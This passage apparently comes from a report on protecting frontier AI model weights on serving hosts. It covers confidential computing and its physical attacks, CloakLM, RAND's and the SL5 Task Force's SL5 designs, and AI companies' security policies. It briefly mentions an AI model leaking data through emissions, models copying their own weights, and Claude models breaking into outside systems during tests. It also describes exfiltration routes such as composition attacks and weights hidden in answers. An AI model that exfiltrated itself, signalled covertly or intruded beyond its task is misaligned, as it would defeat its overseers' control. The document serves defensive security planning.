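The environment may even face more attacks than an ordinary engine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume the attacker controls everything outside the environment, including the host's operating system and network. Such an attacker can interfere with every message to and from the environment and pose as the servers it contacts. Each program inside that handles those messages, including the one that fetches the key, could have an exploitable flaw.

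Old versions cause a subtler problem. Suppose a company releases a fix for a serious flaw in its engine but leaves the old version on the approved list. An attacker who controls a host can start the old version, pass attestation without faking anything, receive the key and then exploit the flaw. The company therefore has to remove the old hash as soon as it can. In the earlier example of a fleet that takes five hours to restart, removing the hash at the start would risk outages, because hosts that haven't been updated yet couldn't reload their weights, while waiting until every host is updated would leave the fleet exposed for five more hours.

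Debug mode needs similar care because it lets engineers look inside the environment. On NVIDIA's GPUs, attestation fails in the corresponding developer mode, but the key service must then withhold the key. If it made an exception for an engineer diagnosing a fault, it would expose the weights.

Confidential computing is most useful against a malicious administrator or a compromised hypervisor. A company still needs separate parsers, small programs and fast patching to defend against malicious requests.

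### Physical attacks

The protection of host memory is also vulnerable to physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that recovered secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments by monitoring the traffic between a processor and its DDR5 memory, the current type in servers. The attack requires physical access to the server, control of its operating system, and equipment that costs less than $1,000.

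These included keys that sign Intel's attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can forge a report that an unprotected machine is protected. The researchers showed that this could also defeat the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, so that a workload runs unprotected even though the checks pass. They didn't have to read HBM or break into the GPU.

Two other attacks published in the autumn of 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, had already broken protected environments on machines with older DDR4 memory. The device used in Battering RAM cost about $50.

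The manufacturers didn't dispute the results. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it had no plans for a fix. Intel said that fully protecting memory against such attacks would make servers considerably more expensive. NVIDIA pointed to physical security in datacentres as an additional safeguard.

That division of labour is reasonable for a company that guards its own building, but physical security there can't stop someone from forging attestation reports elsewhere. A thief who had copied the encrypted weights could buy a suitable server, extract its signing key, and use it to forge a report and request the key that decrypts the weights. Checking the report against a list of approved builds wouldn't stop this, because the forged report would contain the right hashes. The company should therefore also keep a list of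 its own machines and have the key service refuse all others, even those with genuine chips.

Such a list wouldn't stop the team in Habryka's argument, which works for the cloud company and can open a machine that is already listed. Confidential computing makes that team's job harder, since the team can no longer read the weights simply by tapping host memory or PCIe. But TEE.fail shows that a modest budget can be enough to defeat these protections for people with the skill, time and access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 include protection against physical attacks, which Intel and AMD say their current products don't fully provide.

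### Proprietary models on customers' machines

NVIDIA has published a design that depends on this technology even more. It lets an AI company install a proprietary model on a customer's own machines, so the customer doesn't have to send its data to the company. To keep control of the weights, which it couldn't get back once it handed them over, the company delivers the model encrypted, and its key service releases the key only after attestation.

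Each workload runs in its own small confidential virtual machine, which Kubernetes manages like an ordinary container. The design protects secrecy but not availability, so the customer's administrators can start, stop or refuse to run the virtual machine, but they can't look inside it.

This could work well for a model whose theft would only cost its owner some sales, but it is hard to recommend for a model with dangerous abilities. The customer owns the building, so it has the physical access that TEE.fail requires. The customer can also send the engine unlimited malicious requests without the AI company noticing, and it controls the outbound network where an egress limit would be enforced. As with GIFT's encrypted prompts, any misuse filters would have to run inside the protected software, and here nobody at the AI company could review what they catch.

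### Scattering the weights in GPU memory

If anyone who gets past the GPU's access controls can read HBM, a company might at least make its contents hard to use. Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM to do this against an attacker who can copy raw data from GPU memory or PCIe but doesn't control the serving software, and so doesn't know how the data fits together.

Inference engines normally store each layer in order, in long unbroken stretches of memory, so an attacker hardly needs to know where each piece of the model is. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters them across memory in 2 MB pieces. The GPU's page tables keep track of the pieces, so the engine runs as before. CloakLM also fills the PCIe connection with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data over it.

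Jain and colleagues tried to reassemble models from copies of GPU memory, assuming that the attacker knew the model's architecture and had one correct answer to test against. Without CloakLM, they rebuilt up to 11 GB of a Llama model in about eight hours, but with it they couldn't rebuild even 64 MB in the same time. The extra traffic increased the time to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. In a simulated PCIe tap, CloakLM reduced the accuracy of a small stolen classifier from about 90 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing between its two categories.

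The overhead was small once the model was running. Scattering took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and repeating it every 1,500 steps caused no noticeable slowdown. The PCIe traffic slowed loading by about 9 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model and 36 seconds for a 30-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would take around 20 minutes longer to load, although a host with many GPUs might be able to load them in parallel.

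CloakLM was tested on L40S cards, so nobody has shown how it performs on the accelerators that serve frontier models. Jain and colleagues describe these cards as having HBM, but they have GDDR6. The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters. The attack mostly guessed at the order of the pieces, which quickly becomes hopeless when there are many. A 2 MB piece holds about a million 16-bit weights, and a better attacker might use patterns in them to work out which pieces belong together, especially if the stolen model is a fine-tuned version of a public one.

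CloakLM also depends on the host's operating system, hypervisor and firmware being secure, because an attacker who controls them can look up where every piece is. Confidential computing should complement CloakLM, because it could hide those locations from the host's administrators while scattering could protect the readable data in HBM. CloakLM's meaningless PCIe traffic would be a poor fit, though, since the encrypted connection is already slow. Jain and colleagues didn't test the combination.

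## What would withstand a state intelligence service?

In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet use off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It described SL5, the level meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

State intelligence services collect software flaws that nobody has reported, so they may be able to break into a fully patched server. RAND counted 21 high-severity flaws reported over nine years in OpenSSL, which much of the internet relies on for encryption, and noted that attackers often find such flaws years before anyone reports them. In the press release for the study, RAND (2024) put the most capable states' chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's software at more than 80 percent, compared with less than 20 percent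 for an amateur.

RAND's checklist for SL5 relies on isolation and redundancy. It includes a completely isolated network for stored weights, supervised access for everyone, mathematical verification of key hardware, and eight independent layers of security, twice as many as SL4. If an attacker had a 70 percent chance of getting past each layer, the chance of getting past all of them would be

0.7^4 ≈ 24 percent with four layers, and 0.7^8 ≈ 6 percent with eight.

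The improvement is smaller if the layers share a weakness, such as one supplier or one administrator.

The isolation rule had a large exception for weights in production, including those used to serve customers. RAND said companies couldn't meet SL5 for these weights without more research and development. Two detailed proposals have appeared since then: a draft standard from the SL5 Task Force and a datacentre design from RAND.

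### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, works with engineers from AI companies, government security specialists and datacentre operators. It published the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026. The acknowledgements include the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), though being listed doesn't imply endorsement. The draft mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips, and leaves most ordinary controls to later versions.

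Its main use case is an AI company close to automating its own research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to get more value from using its best models for internal research than from selling access to them. The network therefore has to support the work of researchers and AI agents, but it doesn't have to be open to the public. The draft also aims to prevent sabotage and loss of service, which RAND's Security Levels leave out.

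The design has two nested networks. The outer one, called the SL5 Network, is air-gapped from all outside networks. It can include several sites, such as a datacentre and an office in San Francisco, joined by encrypted links. Each link needs two encryption devices in series from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

The weight enclaves inside the SL5 Network are the only places where systems have direct access to protected weights. Each enclave has to stay within one facility, and no network link may join two enclaves directly. Training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) take place in the enclaves. Enclave machines run only programs that the company has tested and signed, and nobody may write and run code on them interactively.

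Suppose an AI agent is looking for a better training method. The model runs in the enclave and proposes an experiment as text. The text crosses into the outer network, where a confined machine runs the experiment, perhaps on a small model that needs less protection. The results go back into the enclave. This keeps the agent's untested code away from the weights.

Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how much data can leave, even if an intruder controls every machine inside. With no public customers to serve, a company could set this cap very low. Smuggling out a terabyte would take nearly eight years at 1,000 tokens a second, compared with 2.9 days at a million. But thousands of busy AI agents might need far more than 1,000 tokens a second. To reduce this traffic, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning text from its answers, summarising results inside the enclave,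 or sending out only high-level plans for less capable models to carry out. They leave the size of the cap to each company.

Anything too large for the cap has to leave on encrypted drives. This is a serious restriction for a company that trains one model at several sites, because the sites normally exchange updates throughout the training run. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that for some kinds of training, the company could carry the updates between sites once a day, though they call this idea speculative.

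### Shielded rooms and supervised people

A computer can leak information even without a network connection. Changing currents in its circuits produce radio waves and small variations in power use, and someone with a sensitive receiver may be able to recover some of the data from these signals. The US government calls its measures against such leaks TEMPEST.

All equipment on the SL5 Network has to be in "Red Zones", rooms built to US intelligence agencies' rules for handling secret information. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Shielding blocks radio waves, and separate power equipment prevents anyone from reading variations in power use. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are not allowed inside. Visitors enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind an employee.

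Racks that process protected weights need shielding of their own, which has to weaken signals by 100 decibels at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. That reduces their power by a factor of

10^(100 ÷ 10) = 10 billion,

so a one-watt signal would leave the rack at a tenth of a billionth of a watt. The second layer of shielding would also help if an AI model tried to send messages by varying its computer's emissions. Thiergart and colleagues mention this possibility but give no example of a model doing it.

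They leave open whether the racks need the full 100 decibels, which affects the price. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argues that the cost of manufacturing the components isn't what prevents such defences. But the operator also has to pay trustworthy inspectors to keep checking the shielding for tampering.

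The draft sorts employees into five sensitivity levels by what they can access. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. At the two highest levels, the company also interviews the employee and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

The obligations also increase with each level. Employees at level 3 must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, those at level 4 must give notice of travel, and those at level 5 accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Only level-5 employees may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Two people, at least one of them at level 5, must also approve operations on the weights.

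These rules make it harder for a foreign service to succeed by recruiting one employee, but they depend on the company noticing that an employee is working for someone else. A private company can consult only the records it is legally allowed to see. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough and say that companies may need government help. They also question whether privacy laws in California and Illinois allow the planned monitoring. California's laws matter here because many of the industry's offices are in San Francisco.

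### Accelerators that can refuse their own host

The draft requires each accelerator in an enclave to protect itself, even from an administrator with full control of the host. A calculation would go roughly like this:

1. The accelerator proves to the sender of the data that it is genuine and runs approved firmware.
2. The data arrive encrypted, so the host can pass them along but can't read them.
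3. The accelerator blocks the host from that part of its memory and only then decrypts the data.
4. It runs the calculation, after checking that the company has signed the program.
5. It encrypts the result before it lets the host back into that memory.

Accelerators also have to encrypt the traffic between them and resist physical tampering, for example by erasing secrets when somebody opens the chip package. The tamper resistance has to cover the chip's compute cores and memory, because data there are unencrypted during computation.

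Current products don't fully meet these requirements. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on the host processor's protected environment to isolate memory and check code. TEE.fail showed that breaking the processor's protection can undermine the GPU's too, and a state might well try a physical attack of that kind.

Signed programs leave another gap, because a hostile host could run them in a different order than intended. Suppose one approved program copies data from one part of memory to another, and a second sends the contents of the output area to the host. Each is harmless in its normal place, but the host could have the accelerator run the first to copy weights into the output area and then the second to send them out. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say current products have no mechanism to prevent it.

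They consider two remedies promising. The first is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that excludes the host processor from the trusted parts of the system and has firmware check that operations run in an approved order. The second is to combine many small operations into a few large programs and verify that these programs can't leak data, alone or together. A company could do this without a chip maker's help, but its engineers would have to repeat much of the work whenever the model's software changed. Nobody has shown that either method works for everything done in an enclave, from training to interpretability research.

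### What the draft leaves unsettled

An air gap doesn't keep out harmful data, because much of a model's training data comes from outside the company. Someone could plant text on the internet that gives a hidden weakness to any model trained on it. The draft requires companies to hold outside data in a separate staging area until it passes automated screening, and to have people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best screening available is insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and say that solving the problem would take a research breakthrough.

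They are also unsure whether a company can secure a long-distance network connection against a state, even with several encryption devices in series. If it can't, large transfers between enclaves would still have to be carried on physical drives, and training one model at several sites might become impractical.

The company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify that a Red Zone meets the rules. The draft leaves open whether such a certificate is worth much compared with one from the government. Scepticism seems justified, because whoever signs it would work for the company that paid for the building and wants to use it.

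### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a data center that only runs an already trained model. RAND classes it as an SL5 facility. Because no training or research happens on the site, operators have far less reason to change the software or let people near the machines.

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer, who works at RAND, and Young (2026) arrived at a design of this kind by listing the steps a generic datacentre performs and removing every step and feature it could do without. They settled on a service that can be slow or intermittent, with fixed software, no networking, custom components, restricted deliveries and few people on site. They concluded that adding controls to general-purpose systems has "limited upside".

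RAND divides its datacentre into partitions that can exchange data only in prescribed ways. It connects them with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. A simple diode is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An intruder can't reverse the flow by changing the software, because the receiving end has no hardware for sending data.

Diodes are an established and fairly cheap technology. SERDP-ESTCP, a US defence research programme, estimates that using them to collect data on a building's energy use can cost less than one business trip to fetch the hard drives. It also notes that diodes may lack the bandwidth for some data-intensive projects and may not suit a system that needs a two-way connection. A system that answers questions needs traffic in both directions, so it would need one diode for questions and another for answers.

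RAND also wants the exchanges between partitions to be formally verified. This means that engineers write an exact description of what a component may do, then prove mathematically that it never does anything else. A message of 1,000 bytes can have

256^1,000 ≈ 10^2,408

different contents, so no test could try them all, but a proof can cover every one. The proof doesn't help if the description itself is wrong or if someone tampers with the hardware. Formal verification is also slow, expert work, which is a good reason to keep the components small and leave out features. A complete inference engine would be much harder to verify than a program that checks the format of a message.

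### One question through the building

The following steps illustrate how these parts could work together, though RAND's layout may divide the work differently. Suppose an emergency planner asks which hospitals a flood is likely to cut off.

1. The planner logs in at an approved terminal. An intake partition checks who they are and turns the question into a list of numbers, one for each token.
2. The list passes through a diode into the partition that holds the model. The intake partition gets no confirmation that it arrived, so it may send the list twice.
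3. A small, verified component checks the length of the list and confirms that each number stands for a real token. It discards anything else.
4. The model computes an answer, using weights that exist only in this partition.
5. Another verified component puts the answer into a fixed format, enforces a limit on its length and sends it through a second diode.
6. An output partition turns the numbers back into text and delivers it to the planner.

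The intake partition, like a separate parser, would keep malicious files away from the weights. An attacker who took over the partition could send the model any question but couldn't pull data back through the diode.

An attacker could still steal the weights through the answers. A well-formed question that exploited a flaw in the inference engine could make the engine hide pieces of the weights in its answers. The diode would carry these answers like any others, and the format check wouldn't detect the hidden data. The limit on length would only slow the theft, so the building would still need an egress limit and a way to check that the model wrote each answer.

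Locking software against changes makes it harder for an intruder to install anything, but also makes flaws harder to repair. The operator of a secure inference data centre would probably have to bring in each repair by hand, after a long inspection, or decide that the flaw was safe to leave because attackers couldn't reach it.

### How the two designs compare

| | SL5 standard | Secure inference data centre |
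|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Developing frontier models and using them inside the company | Running models that are already trained |
| Connectivity | No outside network, encrypted links between the company's sites, and a cap on data leaving each enclave | Limited, with one-way links between partitions |
| Who can use the model | The company's researchers and AI agents | Mainly national security and emergency workers, and users of pilot projects |
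| Software updates | Tested and signed before they enter an enclave, with faster changes allowed outside it | Rare, because the software is fixed |
| Hardware needed | Shielded racks, and accelerators with protections that current products only partly offer | Data diodes and small, purpose-built components |
| Main costs | Secure buildings, vetting, escorts and slower research | Custom engineering, a dedicated building and a less convenient service |
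| Readiness | First draft, with a target of 2028 or 2029 | Possible today according to RAND, but still in need of detailed design and prototypes |
| Described by | Thiergart and colleagues | RAND |

A different assumption about availability helps explain why RAND now says organisations can build its design today, with proven technologies, when two years earlier it judged SL5 impossible. In 2024, RAND assumed that a model had to be available online at nearly all times, as commercial services are. The new design largely gives that up, which removes many of the routes an attacker could use.

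The claim is still untested. RAND recommends that interested organisations begin detailed design and prototyping, so its case rests on engineering arguments rather than attempts to break into a finished building. Even when each part is proven, the combination can have a flaw that nobody anticipated. A prototype with dummy weights would be a good way to test the claim, especially if people with experience of state operations attacked it.

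RAND and the task force also seem to disagree about how much depends on new chips. The task force wants accelerators that protect themselves from their hosts, and doesn't know whether any will be available in time. RAND's confidence suggests that its design can do without some of these protections. This may be because a host with fixed software, in a sealed partition that hardly anyone can enter, is easier to trust than a host in a busy research datacentre. But sealing the partition wouldn't keep out a state that had tampered with the host before delivery.

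### Why neither could run a public chatbot

A service with hundreds of millions of users needs a constant internet connection, which the SL5 Network forbids. To sell access to a model developed on that network, a company would have to put another copy of the weights on hosts outside it. A foreign intelligence service would then target that less protected copy instead of the one inside the network. The standard can therefore protect a model's weights only until the company offers the model to the public.

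That is still useful, because an unreleased model may be the one a foreign state wants most, particularly if it can do AI research. The company could also use the unreleased model to develop a weaker one that would do less harm if stolen, and serve the weaker one to the public.

RAND's design could accept questions from outside, but RAND says that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for general use. A popular chatbot accepts pictures and documents, searches the web, runs code and gets frequent updates, and each of these would add an exchange between partitions that somebody would have to verify. The chatbot's operator would also need enough of these buildings to handle all its traffic. Most customers would switch to another chatbot if answers arrived several minutes late, though emergency planners might accept the delay.

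Protecting a public service this well would probably take a different kind of hardware. RAND's 2024 study recommended adapting the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that banks and others use to hold cryptographic keys. Programs can use the keys through the module, but it doesn't release them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, proposes a similar device for models, called a secure weight module. It would hold the weights and do all the model's calculations inside a tamper-resistant boundary. The host could do little more than send it prompts and receive answers.

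With such a device, an intruder who took over the host could misuse the model and read conversations, but would have no command for copying the weights. But the device would be much harder to build than a bank's module. A key is often only 32 bytes long, while a frontier model may need a terabyte of fast memory and eight or more accelerators, all of which would sit inside the boundary and produce heat. The device would also need some way to load new models, which an attacker could try to abuse. The device remains a proposal, and *AI Security Priorities* ranks it eighth in importance.

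### Should companies start building now?

The main argument for starting early is that the slowest parts take years. Chip makers have to include security features before they send a design to the factory, so a customer who asks for them when the chip goes on sale is too late. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. They cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028. A company that waited until then to order special chips and shielded buildings would run its most valuable models for years without them.

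IAPS points out that building security into a datacentre is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, which is sometimes impossible. It also expects companies to spend too little on security, because if a foreign state steals a model, some of the harm falls on national security and on other companies. This is a good argument for government funding or requirements, since appealing to the companies' own interests would only partly work.

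Well-protected weights could also make international agreements on AI easier to verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that a country checking how another uses its models would have to monitor every copy. Keeping the weights at a few sites would make this feasible, but the inspecting country would need proof that not even insiders could take a copy elsewhere. The paper cites RAND for the view that security against the most capable states could take many years to achieve, and concludes that work should begin early.

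But the drawbacks would be immediate, and the company wouldn't know how much protection it was getting in return. The largest drawback may be slower research. An interpretability researcher might now try 20 small changes to a program in an afternoon. In a weight enclave, each version would need testing and a signature before it could run. If that took a working day each time, the 20 changes would take four weeks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who studied the protection of AI research secrets, also mention effects on remote work, travel and communication. They say organisations have to weigh an idea's value and potential for misuse against the burden of protecting it.

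The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether such measures would work. Some thought SL5 would be a waste of money because the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker. Others thought SL5 would fail, since no system could ever significantly hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company has to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. The most controversial measures were those that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture.

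These objections are much stronger against working under SL5 rules today than against preparing for them. A company can ask for security features in its next chip contract, or choose a site with room for shielding, without slowing down its researchers. If it later decides that SL5 isn't worth the trouble, it will have lost some money but little time. However, one AI company may not buy enough chips to persuade a manufacturer to change a design, so several companies may have to make the same request.

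Companies can also improve their security in the near term while preparing for SL5. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders. RAND says companies could introduce them within six to 12 months. In 2024, RAND generally advised companies to put one level firmly in place before investing in the next, but it said those that need to climb several levels within a few years may have to start on the slowest parts of the higher levels at the same time.

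## How well protected are the hosts in use today?

RAND thinks companies could introduce its SL3 controls within a year, but outsiders can't easily tell whether any of them has. The only direct way to measure a company's Security Level is to let skilled people attack it. Companies can publish lists of their controls, but they have good reasons to keep any exceptions to them secret. Outsiders have to rely on company policies, incident reports, investor filings, and estimates from people who talk to the security teams.

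### An estimate from 2025

Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, gave one such estimate in a conference talk in May 2025 (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). She thought that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, that the most advanced might be starting on SL4, and that some were still at a much lower level. She stressed that companies don't publish this information and that the estimate was her own.

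If Thiergart was right, most laboratories could probably stop a lone professional but could not reliably stop a crime syndicate or a dishonest employee. She had good access, since her task force included about 40 people from across the industry. She also had a reason to emphasise the gap, because the task force exists to close it.

Her estimate is for whole companies, so it may not apply to their serving hosts. She said weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops. One such laptop could lower a company's level even if its hosts were much better protected.

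Thiergart also cited an engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design from Google. The documents weren't model weights, and they were small enough to pass under any practical egress limit. But the case shows that an insider could remove valuable secrets from a company that many people consider a leader in security.

The estimate is well over a year old. Since then, companies have added controls, but attackers have also gained better tools. RAND defines each level by the attackers it stops, so a company that has changed nothing since May 2025 could have dropped a level because amateurs can now rent AI agents that hack.

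### What the companies promise

The five largest American developers of frontier models have all published safety policies that deal with weight theft. The table gives the 2025 versions, except for Anthropic's.

| Company | Policy | Protection it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, with the ASL-3 protections | Organised criminals and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable states |
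| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or hacking, SL3 for those that greatly speed up AI research, SL4 for those that could automate it |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Security controls for models with "High" capabilities, including regular checks by outside auditors; no RAND level |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Protection of high-risk models against hacking and theft; no RAND level |
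| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Enough to stop a motivated thief who doesn't work for a state |

None of these policies includes a commitment to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Even SL4, the highest level in Google DeepMind's framework, is meant to protect against a state's ordinary operations.

xAI made the boldest claim, because it said its protection was already in place. A motivated thief without a state behind them could be a crime syndicate, so the claim amounts to roughly SL3. Meta's policy is harder to interpret. For its most dangerous category of model, it promises protection only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves a lot of room. Meta had also published the weights of its Llama models for years, so it had less reason than the others to worry about theft.

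Google DeepMind recommends its levels to the whole industry and argues that its own precautions would reduce the danger to society only if other companies took similar ones. Anthropic adopted much the same argument when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

### What Anthropic's new policy changed

In its earlier policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, explains that the company had to pause if it couldn't put the required measures in place before a model reached the next capability level.

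Anthropic now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if its competitors match them. If it stopped alone, it might fall behind less careful companies, which it thinks would be bad for safety. According to GovAI, this is why measures such as RAND's Security Levels are recommendations for the industry in version 3, when previously they could have been conditions for Anthropic's own next model.

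A simple example shows how much truth there is in the argument. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is

1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 27 percent.

If one of the three companies reduces its own risk to 1 percent, the total risk falls only to about 20 percent. If all three do so, it falls to 3 percent. So a company acting alone helps, but much less than all three acting together. This argument is weaker when one company is ahead, because a thief then gains far more from its model than from anyone else's.

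The new policy still requires Anthropic to publish regular Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic kept its notes on the AI Safety Levels in an appendix, and its 2026 reports still describe the ASL-3 controls as in use. The August report also lists weight security as a barrier to misbehaviour by Anthropic's own models, so the same controls must stop a model from copying itself.

Anthropic has made some of its promises easier to check. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal to develop, by January 2027, an internal method for getting past its chemical and biological weapons filters that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws). In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met the goal. It could set a similar goal for preventing weight theft, with a date and a standard of comparison.

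In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Such a review could establish whether the redacted caveats matter. But reading a report about a control gives much weaker evidence of whether it works than trying to bypass it.

### What Anthropic disclosed in late 2026

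Anthropic announced security changes on August 31, after Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the tests ran in outside companies' environments, so these incidents weren't break-ins at hosts serving Claude. Some of the changes do affect hosts, though. Anthropic said it was blocking outbound traffic by default on its computing clusters, strengthening identity checks between internal services, and cutting the number of people and programs with access to weights or customer data. It also assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

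These are the right measures. But if Anthropic began to block outbound traffic by default in August 2026, then 15 months after it introduced egress bandwidth controls, some clusters presumably still allowed connections that nobody had specifically approved. Anthropic didn't say whether these clusters included serving hosts.

In October, Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company listed threats to its data and models, including foreign states, its own employees, and spies who might get hired under a false identity. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, so the filing shows which attackers Anthropic worries about but not how likely they are to succeed.

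On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive gave more telling details in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed new laws and described steps Anthropic had already taken. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage about weights. Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks because it wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Amodei added that no security incident had prompted the delay.

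So Anthropic judged that its protection wasn't good enough for the next model. The protection may still have been adequate for the models it already served, since the company expects more capable models to attract stronger attackers.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has also set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said the number was typical of what AI tools were uncovering throughout the industry.

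It is hard to say whether the figure of 18,000 is reassuring without knowing how serious the issues were. If one in a thousand had offered a way to the weights, Anthropic would have closed 18 such routes. That would make the weights safer now, but it would also mean they had been exposed before the fixes. Competitors that haven't searched as hard probably still have similar routes open.

The restricted clusters should make the models inside them substantially more secure. But Mathur doesn't say that the hosts serving the public have the same protections, so an unreleased model may now be much more secure than the Claude models on sale.

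Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or can check when the work is finished. Anthropic alone decides what counts as secure enough. The post also notes that the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, the post accepts that something was probably postponed. This seems a fair reading, since that risk gives a company a reason to be truthful, although it does not replace a security audit.

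### Machines in other companies' buildings

Anthropic depends on other companies for much of its hardware. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* names Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom as Anthropic's infrastructure suppliers, and reports that Anthropic warned investors that the big cloud providers also compete with it.

Its newest large supplier is a competitor too. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic agreed between May and October 2026 to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models. It expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, probably in December. Its agreement with Amazon is worth at least $110 billion over ten years, or an average of

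$110 billion ÷ 120 months ≈ $0.9 billion a month.

The newspaper doesn't report what Anthropic will run on SpaceXAI's machines. If Anthropic trains or serves Claude there, the weights will be in the memory of computers in a direct competitor's building. Anthropic's earlier policy required it to document how models in a partner's environment would meet its security standard, and the dispute over cloud staff was about whether any such arrangement could be good enough. Anthropic is adding capacity so quickly that an assessment from 2025 would cover only part of the machines it uses now.

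OpenAI also rents machines from companies including Microsoft and Oracle. Google and Meta own many of their datacentres, so they have fewer outside employees to guard against there, but they still have to guard against their own.

### Has anyone stolen a model from a serving host?

The best-known leaks of restricted weights happened after the developers had shared the files with outsiders, not through a break-in at a serving host. Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers in 2023, and somebody posted the files online. In the other case, an employee of an early customer leaked a Mistral model, according to the company.

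The attack on NEAR AI shows that criminals do get into inference servers, but the published account doesn't mention weights.

A lack of reported thefts from serving hosts would be only weak evidence that the hosts are safe. A company might never notice a theft, or might notice and prefer to keep quiet, and a foreign intelligence service would have no reason to announce its success.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone has stolen a particular model, and a 20 percent chance that such a theft would have become public by now. After hearing nothing, the chance that the model has been stolen is

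(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 8 percent.

Both starting figures are invented, but as long as most thefts stay secret, silence can't change the estimate much.

### Standards without a test

Guo and Tomlinson write that AI datacentres lack established security standards, guidelines and best practices of their own. Their draft for NIST is meant to inform future guidelines. They recommend continuous identity checks, hardware roots of trust, confidential computing and human approval before a model goes into production. They also mention that some high-security datacentres can limit the rate of traffic in and out. The advice is voluntary, and the draft doesn't define security levels or a test for meeting them.

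It may still become binding on some companies. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, predicts that parts of the final version could enter government contracts, as happened with NIST's SP 800-53. A company that wanted to sell AI services to the US government would then have to comply. The firm helps clients comment on such drafts, so it has an interest in presenting them as important, but the SP 800-53 precedent supports its prediction.

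The European standards body ETSI has gone further into detail. In June 2026, it published TS 104 033, a specification for the platforms that run AI workloads. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* lists several requirements that bear directly on serving hosts:

- nobody may log in remotely to an account with root-level rights;
- the platform must support secure boot;
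- accelerators that several customers share should keep their work separate;
- models should stay protected in storage, in transit and during processing, with decryption tied to particular hardware.

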